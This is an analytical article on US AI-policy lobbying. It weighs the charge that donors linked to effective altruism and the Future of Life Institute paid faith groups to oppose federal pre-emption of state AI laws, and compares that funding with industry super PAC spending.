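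The Alliance for Secure AI concentrates on Republicans. It lobbies, runs publicity campaigns and organises local supporters. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, helped build the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, and worked to elect Ted Cruz, the senator who later led the fight for the moratorium. His wife, Randan Steinhauser, leads the alliance's Faith Coalition and has worked on campaigns in more than 30 states. She says she wasn't following AI at all two years earlier, and started when she learned that people might lose control of a superintelligence.

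### Did secular donors buy religious voices?

The Dossier's *The Missionaries of AI Doom*, a newsletter article hostile to AI regulation, accuses groups linked to effective altruism of "paying faith communities to carry their regulatory agenda". It argues that the donors don't share believers' values and want to use their moral credibility. It says that representatives of the Future of Life Institute gave journalists the evangelicals' letter to Trump, and that the institute sponsored a conference where Max Tegmark and Johnnie Moore shared a panel. It also says Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, funds much of ARI's work through his giving organisation.

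Parts of the charge are well founded. The institute pays religious groups to work on AI, and its request for proposals strongly favors its own concerns. ARI issued the press release for the November letter. One of the 43 signatories belonged to Organized Intelligence, which the institute had funded that year. Toscano also signed, and the description of the "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" grant fits his employer, the Institute for Family Studies, though it might fit another institute. A senator who received the letter could reasonably have wanted to know about these connections.

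But The Dossier exaggerates when it says that the institute funds faith communities only if they adopt its agenda. Applicants choose their own red lines, and they may not spend the money on lobbying or supporting candidates. These rules still leave some room for influence, since a pastor who learns about AI on a funded course may later phone a senator in his own time. The institute also judges applications for relevance, so a group that thought superintelligence harmless would probably not have won a grant.

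The dates also weaken the charge. The institute planned to choose the recipients of its religious programme in May 2026, but faith leaders sent both letters on pre-emption in 2025. Earlier grants could have paid for some of that work, yet the June letter doesn't read as if a group preoccupied with extinction dictated it. A cynic could reply that the donors wanted the moratorium to fail and didn't care which reasons the clergy gave.

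Believers also have their own reasons for concern about AI. Southern Baptists wrote about AI and the image of God in 2019, and the Vatican had been talking to technology companies for years before the grants. Toscano told Chow that developers who ignore religious wisdom are bound to make AI that is bad for people. Randan Steinhauser bases her argument on her Catholic faith. Money could still have made a difference, because a sincere pastor can travel, publish and organise far more with a grant than without one. Donors may have amplified existing religious concern about AI and steered it towards superintelligence.

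To test the charge properly, an investigator would compare what each group said about AI before and after it received money with what similar unfunded groups said over the same period. If the funded groups began to talk about uncontrollable machines while the others kept talking about chatbots and sermons, the donors probably changed the message. The new grants are recent enough for someone to start this comparison now.

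### The industry's political spending

Companies and investors on both sides of the AI debate have spent far more on politics than the institute offered religious groups. HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter that draws on The Intercept's analysis of federal election records, describes two rival networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future, whose biggest donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, more than 80 times the maximum for the institute's religious grants. The network wants a single national framework for AI, which reporters at the news site NOTUS interpret as a way to block state laws.

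Its rival, Public First, opposes pre-emption and also has industry funding. Anthropic reportedly gave an associated nonprofit $20 million, on condition that it not spend the money on elections, and Dario Amodei gave $1 million. The faith leaders who defended state laws were on the same side on pre-emption as Anthropic, one of the companies building the most advanced AI.

In a Democratic primary in New York, the Leading the Future network spent about $8.2 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First's network spent about $13.2 million for him. Bores lost by about four points. The winner had the support of the governor and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, so neither network can be sure what effect its spending had.

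It is as hard to show that money caused a political result as it is to show that a letter from clergy did, and money is sometimes harder to trace. The Future of Life Institute publishes descriptions of the religious projects it funds, but Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.
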